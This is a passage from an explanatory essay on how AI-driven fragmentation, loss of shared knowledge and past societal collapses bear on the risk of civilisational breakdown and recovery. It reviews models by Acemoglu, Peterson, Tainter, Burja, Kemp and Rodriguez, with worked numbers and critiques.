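She also answers the objection that her model is too complex to help anyone predict or prevent a catastrophe. She argues that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects real interdependencies that are missing from the paperclip story. Researchers could look for warning signs that a system is nearing a threshold, and use simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. This is a fair case for doing the research, but nobody can use the accumulative hypothesis to estimate the probability of collapse until those simulations exist and have been checked against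 real crises.

### Breakdown through limited AI

MISTER does not require superintelligence, and writers on internet forums have imagined breakdowns with even less capable AI. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with what websites are designed to maximise. A search engine succeeds when users quickly find a link and do not come back, whereas a social media site is designed to keep them as long as possible. The post notes that heavy, passive use of social media is correlated with poorer mental health, though this does not show which causes the other.

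According to the wider series, such systems also boost divisive issues and weaken social cohesion, the willingness of people to act for one another's benefit. The series takes this idea from the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought that empires begin with strong cohesion and fall as they lose it. On this account, nations could break up before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over.

However, the series defines collapse broadly enough to include hyperinflation, a civil war, or a fall in average life expectancy below 65. The German state survived hyperinflation in 1923, when a loaf of bread in Berlin cost 200 billion marks. A prediction that includes such episodes will come true more often than a prediction of lasting collapse, but we learn much less from it about humanity's future.

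A science-fiction story on the EA Forum comes closer to describing fragmentation as a loss of know-how. Companies replace architects, air traffic controllers and electricity experts with chatbots that sound convincing but do the work badly. The few remaining experts spend their time fixing the mistakes. As their numbers fall, the AI systems have less good work to learn from and get worse. Planes crash, blackouts become frequent, and a new missile-warning system mistakes escaped balloons for a nuclear attack. The war that follows sends humanity back to the Stone Age.

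The story's author thinks this scenario is very unlikely, but more likely than the usual stories of AI doom, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people. It doesn't need hostile or mistaken goals, since a friendly system can be just as incompetent. But the scenario requires AI to remain worse than the experts it replaces, which rapid progress has made harder to assume. The author anticipates this objection and argues that the danger remains as long as people's confidence in AI grows faster than its abilities. That is reasonable for a job such as running a missile-warning system, where one bad error could be catastrophic. Even so, a nuclear war destroys civilisation in the story, and the loss of expertise only makes that war possible.

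### Resistance and the "social singularity"

The story's author doubts it would come true, expecting the public to turn against AI and demand regulation long before the end. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios mainly for neglecting such reactions. He discusses two in detail, MISTER and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, and argues that both use only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. Because they leave out feedback that slows or reverses the process, society in these scenarios slides towards disaster almost unopposed.

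Jedlička expects opposition to AI because workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Writers in the American film and television industry have already gone on strike over AI, among other things, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. He notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, which may help it absorb mass job losses better than the United States. Decline is therefore unlikely to happen at the same speed everywhere.

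The criticism is right about MISTER's plot but overstated when applied to Kasirzadeh's theory. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she says that collapse comes when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Still, in her scenario, no election, strike or court case changes the course of events during more than a decade of disruption. That omission matters because if protest and regulation cut the loop's r from 0.9 to 0.5, the total harm would fall from ten times the initial harm to twice.

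Jedlička's own alternative depends on a distinction between two kinds of singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in the development of AI, such as an explosion in its intelligence. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in how society behaves. People cause it because they expect the technological singularity and act as if it were near or inevitable. Their reaction must be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation does not qualify.

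A social singularity can happen before the technology arrives, and even if it never does. Jedlička compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But if enough people believe that superintelligence is coming and fear it, they may stop its development and so make the prediction false. People may also ignore the warnings, and the technology may arrive anyway.

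Resistance weakens the case for a smooth slide into collapse more than the case for collapse itself, because it does not necessarily correct a society's problems. Jedlička expects some of it to be violent, perhaps as a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs, and a revolt could itself be the shock that a weakened society fails to absorb. He acknowledges that governments might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupts without warning. He does not specify when resistance would repair a society rather than destroy it, so his paper widens the range of possible futures without showing which are probable.

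### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expects decline, but he thinks the cause is that the world's cultures have become too alike, which is almost the opposite of fragmentation. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that people have always changed their customs and values, often for the worse. A few centuries ago this did limited damage because the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures living close to starvation. Those that made many bad changes lost out to their neighbours through famine, disease or war, so the cultures that survived mostly had habits that worked.

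Hanson thinks this process has largely stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that the peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, which then gave way to a single elite culture that dominates the world. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth, health and peace, and activists push for large changes in values for reasons that have little to do with cultural survival. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change that neither follows a programme evolution favoured long ago nor is tested against competitors. He expects a thousand unchecked changes to do harm overall, even though any single one may be harmless.

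Variety makes it less likely that every culture will make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a culture has an even chance of adopting some ruinous habit in the next century. The chance that ten cultures all adopt it is one in 1,024 if each develops independently, but one in two if they all copy a single world culture.

Hanson supports his view with an analogy to companies. Most innovation in an industry, he says, comes from better companies replacing worse ones, and company cultures tend to decay even though managers have the money, power and motive to stop it. His interviewer, who had turned two companies around, guessed that about a third of such attempts succeed, and Hanson suspected that the true figure was lower. He grants that civilisations differ from companies, but he thinks they are harder to repair because their leaders have weaker incentives and less control. Hanson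 sees falling birth rates as the main sign that the dominant culture is already failing. In a 2024 talk summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he predicted centuries of shrinking population and very little innovation. The Amish and Mennonites might eventually become dominant, because their numbers double about every twenty years, a rate that would multiply a group about a thousandfold in two centuries.

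That summary raises the question of from whose point of view this is a problem. If fast-growing religious communities replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working just as Hanson says it should. Hanson replied that people value things in their own culture and would lose them, and that Romans who loved Roman culture likewise had reason to resist its fall. This is a good reason for a liberal to worry, but it concerns one culture's survival more than humanity's. In a similarly personal passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes losing his trust in a culture he had deeply loved.

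Other critics doubt the prediction itself. The Amish may become more liberal as their numbers grow, or people in rich countries may start having more children again. Selection is also no longer the only way to correct a mistake. In a pandemic, scientists can develop a vaccine, so a society doesn't have to die out and be replaced by one with better habits. Hanson's point about companies partly answers this, since managers often know what is wrong and still fail to fix it. A vaccine is also much easier to test than a change in family life, so science may correct some mistakes and miss the ones that worry him most. Another critic questions the word "drift", because some cultural changes seem to have a consistent direction. These changes may persist because they benefit individuals at the expense of the group. If so, a society might control them through its own rules, without being replaced by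 a rival.

Hanson said in his talk that the outcome would be "not existential", and a decline over several centuries is too slow to be a collapse in the usual sense. His diagnosis matters here mainly because it conflicts with a common remedy for fragmentation, which is to give people more in common through a shared culture and trusted worldwide institutions. Hanson would expect these to spread the same mistakes everywhere. The conflict is smaller if people share ways of testing facts but let customs vary. Communities could accept the same measurements of a bridge or a vaccine and still raise their children very differently.

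## How reliance on AI could shrink shared knowledge

Societies lost know-how and agreement long before AI existed, but knowledge collapse, the shrinking of a society's shared stock of knowledge, is more closely linked to AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), models how this could happen in a community whose members all get good AI advice about their own situations. They make better decisions at first, but may later make much worse ones because the advice has removed their reason to learn.

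Daron Acemoglu won a Nobel prize in 2024 for other work, and social media posts soon presented the paper as proof that AI would destroy human knowledge. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the paper proves only that knowledge collapses if certain conditions hold.

### Why good advice discourages learning

A doctor needs to know how diseases work in general and what symptoms a particular patient has. The symptoms are of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a stronger version of this, that knowledge of one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge.

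People usually acquire both kinds through the same effort. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary of the research, gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gets a working system. Posting the solution on a public forum mostly helps strangers, so the engineer has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work on the problem.

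When an AI system fixes an engineer's bug, the engineer loses the reward for learning to fix it, and strangers lose the write-up the engineer would have shared. Everyone has acted sensibly, but general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear, so a community that contributes less will gradually know less. Learning about one's own case then becomes less useful too, which further discourages people from making the effort.

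### The model in equations

Each person in the model makes two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about their own case. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The errors follow a bell curve, and a guess's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. G(p), the chance that a guess with precision p is right, is zero at a precision of 0, about 68 per cent at 1 and about 95 per cent at 4.

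With the notation slightly simplified, a person's expected payoff is

U = v·G(X) + w·G(X)·G(Y) − L^α/α

Here X is the precision of the community's shared general knowledge, and Y is the precision of the person's knowledge of their own case. Getting only the general guess right is worth v, and also getting the guess about their own case right adds w, with v + w = 1. The last term is the burden of L, the effort spent on learning, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that burden rises.

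Knowledge of one's own case comes from three sources:

Y = s + λL + τ

People start with a precision of s, gain λ for each unit of effort, and gain τ from the AI, so τ measures how accurate its advice is. They increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

w·G(X)·λ·g(Y) = L^(α−1)

The slope g(Y) is how much a little more precision improves the chance of being right. It shrinks as Y grows, so more accurate AI reduces effort. A larger stock of general knowledge raises G(X), which increases effort.

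The next generation inherits a stock of

X′ = 1 / [D + 1/(X + μ·I·L)]

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn, μ is how much each unit of their effort adds to general knowledge, and D is how much the world changes between generations. If D were zero, the stock would never shrink. Knowledge fades in this model only because it goes out of date, never because people forget it or die without passing it on.

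The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose 100,000 people pool their knowledge, α is 1.2, D is 0.1, v is 0, and w, s, λ and μ are all 1. A community that starts with plenty of general knowledge eventually settles at these levels:

| AI accuracy (τ) | General knowledge (X) | General guess right | Own-case guess right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 9.0 | 99.7% | 68% | 68% |
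| 0.7 | 4.2 | 96% | 81% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 85% | 84% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The last column nearly equals welfare here because the cost of effort is tiny. It rises with AI accuracy until accuracy reaches about 0.7, then falls. Once accuracy passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, the stock of knowledge can no longer sustain itself at any level and shrinks to zero.

The decline is slow enough to miss, and anyone who studied the early users would find only benefits. If AI with an accuracy of 1.2 arrives in a community that has never had AI, the first generation gets both guesses right 86 per cent of the time, far more often than before. The figure then drops a little with each generation, returning to 68 per cent after about ten.

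### What decides whether the stock collapses

Shared knowledge can collapse suddenly only if people sharply cut their effort to learn when learning becomes less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response by an elasticity, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage change in effort for a 1 per cent change in its reward. Collapse becomes a trap only if the elasticity is above 4, so that a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. Their illustration uses an elasticity of 5.

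Above 4, the outcome can also depend on a community's starting stock. With an AI accuracy of 1.0, the illustrative community has a tipping point at a stock of about 0.08, where people get the general guess right only 22 per cent of the time. The stock rises to 2.0 if it starts above this point and falls to zero if it starts below.

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how much less people learn as AI answers improve, and they expect the effect to vary between occupations. Doctors and engineers are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine answers well, since they have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable. The missing measurement is the most important gap in the case for collapse. But a weak response offers less protection than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. In the original model, it rules out a sudden collapse, but the stock of shared knowledge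 still shrinks as AI improves, and welfare still falls towards zero if accuracy increases without limit.

Better pooling protects the stock of shared knowledge because the same effort reaches more people. In the illustration, collapse becomes unavoidable at an AI accuracy of about 1.15. If only 10,000 people pool their knowledge, that threshold falls to about 0.56, so the AI accuracy that was best for the larger community would make collapse unavoidable in the smaller one. With a million people, the threshold rises to about 1.8. Each tenfold increase in community size therefore raises the threshold only modestly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for very large communities, the threshold grows with the logarithm of community size.

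In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that collect and redistribute people's beliefs. They find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. A universal chatbot may therefore be a poorer substitute for many separate forums than its size suggests.

The model also implies an unusual policy in which a government suspends AI advice until the stock of shared knowledge recovers, then permanently limits how accurate the advice may be. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically hopeless, since no company wants to make its product worse and no leading country would hold its companies back. They prefer to improve how knowledge is pooled, which always raises welfare in the model.

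### Peterson's narrowing of knowledge

The political scientist Andrew Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" two years earlier for a different process. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a community that keeps contributing but draws on an ever narrower range of ideas. In one of his examples, repeated by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asks a chatbot what causes inflation, and it answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't false, but it leaves out what other schools of economics think.

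Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of his simulation, 25 people choose whether to learn from the whole curve, to learn more easily from AI, or not to learn at all. The AI covers only the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge consists of the last 100 things people learned. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current range of public knowledge to be all there is to know.

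He measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as other learning, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price.

People in the simulation can resist this narrowing, because neglected ideas become more valuable and anyone who notices can benefit by looking for them. The faster they notice, the less the range of ideas narrows. Without new generations, rare ideas become less common, but the loss does not keep growing. The damage is also small if the AI leaves out only very rare ideas, those more than two standard deviations from the mean.

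The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI leaves out, and Peterson assumes that amount rather than measuring it. He did run a small test, in which he asked two language models to list twenty languages, a hundred times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Both models were small even by the standards of 2024, so the test is weak evidence about current systems. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects his idea with the tendency of AI models to give similar answers.

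Peterson's version matters for societal collapse because emergencies often call for rare knowledge. Most engineers never have to restart a power grid after a total shutdown, and a summary of how grids work could easily leave out how to do it.

### Whether people are contributing less

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to those sites and regions in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that the decline has continued. The comparisons make it harder to attribute the fall to a general loss of interest in such sites. But new knowledge may have fallen by less than a quarter, since the missing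 questions may have been easy ones that the site had already answered.

A 2025 study found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the study, which two of them co-wrote.

The evidence that people lose skills is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with or without a language model. Those who used the model showed weaker connectivity between brain areas, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the tool. Kallel and El Louadi warn that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking. Forgetting an essay also does not show that a profession would lose its know-how.

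Workplace studies look more encouraging, but their results are compatible with the model, which predicts that individuals will do better at first while the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that customer-support staff solved problems faster with AI, and that the least experienced gained most. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that professionals wrote faster and better with AI. These gains would count against the model if people used the time they saved to produce more public knowledge, but neither study measured whether they did.

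Kallel and El Louadi propose watching whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This would usefully test the wider worry, since AI systems learn from what people publish. But it would not quite test the original equations, in which AI accuracy stays fixed and the advice becomes useless only because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

### Machines that add to the stock

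Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their main model that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has given biologists a large body of public knowledge. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by writing up a quick repair as instructions others can use.

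Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in the original paper. If AI improves pooling, the stock of general knowledge still falls to zero as AI becomes extremely accurate, provided pooling improves slowly enough by comparison. If AI produces general knowledge itself, the stock shrinks as the advice gets better but no longer falls to zero. They conclude that their main results still hold.

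Judging by the illustrative community, welfare may behave quite differently. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of precision to general knowledge in each generation, little more than a hundredth of what people added before they had AI. At an accuracy of 1.2, the stock now settles at about 3.1 instead of zero, and people get both guesses right 79 per cent of the time, slightly more than the best result in the table. As accuracy increases further, that share approaches 90 per cent. People then make better decisions than they did without AI, even though they know less. Other numbers would give other results, so this example does not refute the model, but it does show that the gloomiest conclusion can depend on AI contributing almost exactly nothing to general knowledge.

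The assumption that AI depends on people for new knowledge is most plausible where answers are hard to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof or the result of a game, so AI can learn new things in those areas without human help. It is harder to see how AI could work out on its own why a particular town's water pumps keep failing.

### Contributions that move elsewhere

Programmers who no longer post on Stack Overflow may still explain their solutions in company documents or in conversations with a chatbot. Kallel and El Louadi note that the public record would then shrink even if total knowledge had not changed. This possibility seriously weakens the evidence that knowledge is being lost, but it is only partly reassuring, because outsiders cannot find, correct or pass on what is in a company's private records, and it may disappear with the company.

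Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical people within each generation and no overlap between generations. She argues that including older people would change the results about stability. Real communities contain people who learned their trade before AI and can teach others, which should at least slow the decline in shared knowledge. But they can protect that knowledge for longer than one lifetime only if younger people still want to learn from them.

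History also gives some reason to doubt that reliance on AI will shrink shared knowledge. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people forgetful, and Peterson mentions a twelfth-century Chinese scholar, Yeh Meng-te, who blamed books for a decline in scholarship. Knowledge grew anyway. Kallel and El Louadi think these false alarms should make us consider collapse less likely, but they accept that AI differs from books in an important way, because it can do the reasoning for its user rather than just store the results.

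### A smaller stock and a failing society

Total collapse in the model means that people can no longer get the general part of a decision right, which leaves them no better off than if they had no information. The equations contain no food supply, government or sudden shock, so they cannot show that even this loss would cause a society to break down. They also treat general knowledge as a single quantity, while a real society could lose most of what it knows about one programming language and still know how to keep its water clean.

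The fields a society most depends on may also be the best protected against losing shared knowledge. People contribute to programming forums voluntarily and can stop at once, whereas medicine and electrical engineering require years of training. The MIT Stone Center expects AI to erode knowledge in such professions without eliminating it.

However, compulsory training may not preserve tacit knowledge, because people learn much of it at work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide (2025) in which firms automate the simple tasks they used to give to beginners. Each firm saves money, but beginners spend less time working beside experts and learn less from them. A power company could lose its know-how this way while all its engineers were still qualified, and it might not notice until the experienced ones retired.

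## What past collapses show about lost knowledge and recovery

Samo Burja, who runs a research firm that studies institutions, thinks civilisations can lose know-how without noticing, as a power company can when its experienced engineers retire. If he is right, skills should disappear before institutions fail. If institutions usually fail first, lost knowledge is a result of collapse rather than its cause. Past collapses also give some evidence of whether a future one would be permanent, as an AI takeover would be.

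### Forgotten skills, rising costs and greedy elites

In Palladium's *Why Civilizations Collapse* (2024), Burja argues that large institutions depend on "social technology", the methods of organising people that let a state prevent famine or a factory build cars. Few people understand these methods as a whole, and much of what they know is hard to teach. A pharaoh's son, for example, had to learn how to handle Egypt's powerful families and inherit enough power to use that knowledge. When a succession fails, an institution can keep its routines for years by relying on other institutions that still work. It may also hide the loss, as an institute of pottery would if it could no longer train good potters. Burja cites Fogbank as a modern case and thinks civilisations collapse when such losses spread through their most important institutions.

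Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* summarises Joseph Tainter's 1988 book of the same name, which attributes collapse to rising costs. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and specialists, but after a certain point each addition costs more and achieves less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left to deal with a war, a drought or an epidemic.

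A made-up formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a society with complexity C gains benefits of 10√C and pays a cost of C, which leaves

surplus = 10√C − C

As complexity rises from 25 to 64, benefits rise from 50 to 80, but the surplus falls from 25 to 16. At 100 there is no surplus. A society can therefore produce more than ever while becoming easier to break. Tainter thinks no modern state can avoid this by becoming less complex, because its rivals would dominate it. He also doubts that research can solve the problem, since better software cannot replace an army or a court system. A plentiful new source of energy could postpone collapse by sustaining the complexity.

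Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on two databases, Seshat and Mortality of States, which cover hundreds of collapsed regimes and empires. Kemp argues that corrupt elites seized these states' resources and that the resulting inequality eventually brought the states down. Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* explains that the title compares such states to the biblical giant because their apparent strengths, including autocracy and complexity, conceal weaknesses. Kemp finds that more democratic societies tend to last longer.

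In 2023 Kemp and several colleagues published a survival analysis of premodern states, the method doctors use to study how long patients live, and found that states became more vulnerable with age. An ageing state might have too many officials, an entrenched elite or forgotten skills. In all three explanations, a society weakens before the shock that finishes it, so evidence that old states are fragile does not decide between them.

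The theories differ about what goes wrong first. If Tainter is right, taxes and staff should grow while results get worse, and skills should last until nobody can pay for them. Kemp's theory implies that wealth and power concentrate first, and that unequal autocracies fall sooner than their neighbours. Burja's implies that the quality of work drops while budgets and staffing still look normal. Researchers can test Kemp's prediction by comparing many states, but testing Tainter's requires records of costs and results, which few ancient states left.

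Burja's account is the hardest to test. He writes that science or philosophy could be in deep crisis today without anyone knowing, so institutions that look healthy can't count as evidence against him. He says that an "intellectual dark age" has always preceded the material one, but gives no dates to show which came first. He also includes a mass loss of knowledge in his definition of collapse, so every collapse involves one by definition.

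Even good physical evidence may not show which theory of collapse is right. Burja points to the fall in lead pollution from Roman mines as the empire declined, a sign that mining shrank. But the miners could have lost their skills, their customers or their protection from raiders. He compares Rome's decline to an economy shrinking by 1 per cent a year for two centuries. That would leave 13 per cent of the original economy, although people might hardly notice the change in any one year.

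Burja complains that scholars of collapse often choose a moral first and look for facts afterwards. Edward Gibbon's claim that Rome fell because decadence had destroyed its citizens' civic virtue is a famous example, and *mapping out collapse research* reports that researchers now consider it discredited. But Burja also starts from a thesis, openly stated, that a tiny number of gifted founders create the institutions everyone else depends on. Someone who believes that will naturally look for lost know-how when institutions fail.

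### How Greece lost writing

In the thirteenth century BCE, kings ruled much of Greece from palaces such as Mycenae and Pylos. Their scribes recorded sheep, cloth, bronze and rations on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952 and showed that its language was an early form of Greek, though Palladium attributes the script to the Minoans of Crete.

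The rulers of Mycenae and Tiryns strengthened their fortifications during the thirteenth century BCE, possibly because they feared an attack. Around 1200 BCE, fires destroyed most of the palaces. Jehn, in *The end of the Bronze Age*, dates the wider collapse to between about 1200 and 1150 BCE. In that time the Mycenaean kingdoms and the Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, broke up, and Egypt lost control of the Levant. People in Greece went on farming, making pots and working metal, but archaeologists have found no Linear B tablets from after the palaces fell. Greeks began writing again in the eighth century BCE, about four hundred years later, with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians.

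The tablets are strong evidence that the scribes had not forgotten their craft before the collapse. The scribes wrote on unbaked clay and kept most records only for the current year. The tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them, so scribes were still working in the palaces' last months. Some of the final tablets from Pylos list men posted to watch the coast.

Greece lost its writing because its institutions had failed. According to Burja, the loss was so complete because only a small elite could write. As far as anyone knows, Greeks used Linear B almost entirely for palace business, so once the palaces were gone, scribes had no employer and no reason to train successors.

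Burja could reply that the kings had already forgotten how to govern, and the lists of sheep are not evidence for or against that. Tainter could also explain the collapse by the expense of the palaces, and Kemp by the elites who ran them. Other possible causes include drought, earthquakes, raiders from the sea and the failure of trade. Jehn calls this the most mysterious collapse he has come across.

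Palladium describes a "total disappearance of writing", which is true of Greece but not of the whole region. Scribes in Egypt and Mesopotamia kept writing, and Cypriots later used a script descended from their Bronze Age one. Burja also claims that losing knowledge makes a collapse last longer, which fits the case better. Greek rulers would have struggled to rebuild a large administration without writing, though they may have had little need for one.

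### Whether the survivors would die out

A modern collapse could be permanent in two ways. Humanity could die out, or people could survive without ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, studied extinction first. She imagined a collapse in which almost all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems fail together for more than six months, and considered three disasters that might cause one:

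| Share of people the disaster kills | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure and climate | Fairly unlikely |

Millions or billions more would die afterwards from hunger and violence. But 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and others could live on leftover food while they learned to grow their own. Rodriguez thinks the population would have to fall to between 8,000 and 80,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

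The main reason for her optimism is that survivors would be scattered. If each of n groups has a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = qⁿ

Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance of dying out is hard to believe for groups that large.

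The result depends heavily on each group's chance of survival being independent of the others'. If something that would kill every group, such as a persistent engineered disease, has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her figures too low, but she thinks most droughts, floods and outbreaks would be local.

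Rodriguez also considers evidence that people without local knowledge do badly. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the facts that might have saved such explorers, and found almost all of them or close substitutes. A handbook can supply facts, but hunting seals also takes practice. She expects that perhaps 5 to 25 per cent of people without experience could feed themselves while they learned, which is still far more than the species needs to survive.

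### Whether industry would come back

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether survivors of a collapse would regain modern technology. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

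She starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the Industrial Revolution, then estimates how much faster or slower progress would be the second time:

| What would change | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
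| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

These factors multiply to make progress about 3 to 90 times faster, so recovery takes between 100 and 3,700 years. A more pessimistic estimate, which assumes the Industrial Revolution came unusually early, is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Books contribute much less to this result than institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method. Without the contribution of institutions and values, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez calls her estimate of this factor very speculative. Knowledge fragmentation also threatens it more directly than the other factors, since a society that stopped accepting common tests of truth before it collapsed might pass on many books but very little of the scientific method.

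Stored knowledge would help. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare. Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* how, after the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of civilisation's most important books. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought enough university libraries would survive.

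But books do not guarantee that people will use what is in them. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. She thinks books would protect a modern society from such losses, but medieval libraries held copies of a treatise by the architect Vitruvius that describes the ingredients of Roman concrete.

Asked which skills might disappear, Rodriguez said in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that the most useful knowledge is usually the most common. Brain surgeons are rare, but many people know that germs cause disease. No single person knows how to run a power grid, though some of the manuals would survive. She expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most. At the fastest growth rate in history, about 2.2 per cent a year,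 a population reduced by nine-tenths would return to its former size in about a century. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears caution that populations do not automatically grow, and today's birth rates partly support this.

Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) reaches a longer estimate by adding up historical stages. The change from foraging to settled farming takes about 2,000 years, and the growth of a complex pre-industrial society takes another 2,500, a figure from a study of 23 regions in the Seshat database. Industrialisation adds about 500 years, for a total of 5,000, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. China moved most of its workers out of farming in fifty years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised.

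These estimates assume good conditions, and Jehn is unsure that every stage would happen again. Humans lived as foragers for most of our species' history before they started farming, and the Industrial Revolution may have begun only once. He thinks people would likely return to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years if the environment is not too badly damaged, but he considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

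One reason for his doubt is that earlier generations have already burned much of the most accessible coal. Rodriguez replies that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain did in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood. Ord adds that they could melt down scrap iron and reopen abandoned mines. He also points out that isolated peoples have independently built civilisations at least seven times. Haydn Belfield, whose work Rodriguez drew on, also discusses resources in his chapter on recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*.

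In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for leaving coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it to rebuild. He still expects humanity to recover from losing 99 per cent of its people. One reader remembers his estimates as a 95 per cent chance of recovery with accessible coal and 90 per cent without. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best. Even those who expect recovery are less confident about repeated collapses, since each recovery would use up more of the easily accessible coal.

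Rodriguez's draft puts the odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent, but this is only the chance that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes don't wipe humanity out before recovery is complete. The calculation assumes that humanity will recover if it survives long enough, which Jehn doubts.

It also depends on how one estimates the natural risk of extinction. Ord and two colleagues calculated limits on it from how long humans have already survived. If the risk is one in 870,000 a year, a figure based on the whole genus *Homo*, humanity has a 96 per cent chance of lasting 33,000 years. From our own species' record alone, they were nearly certain that the risk is below one in 14,000 a year. At that upper limit, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The draft says 32 per cent, which does not match its own inputs.

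### What a historical base rate can show

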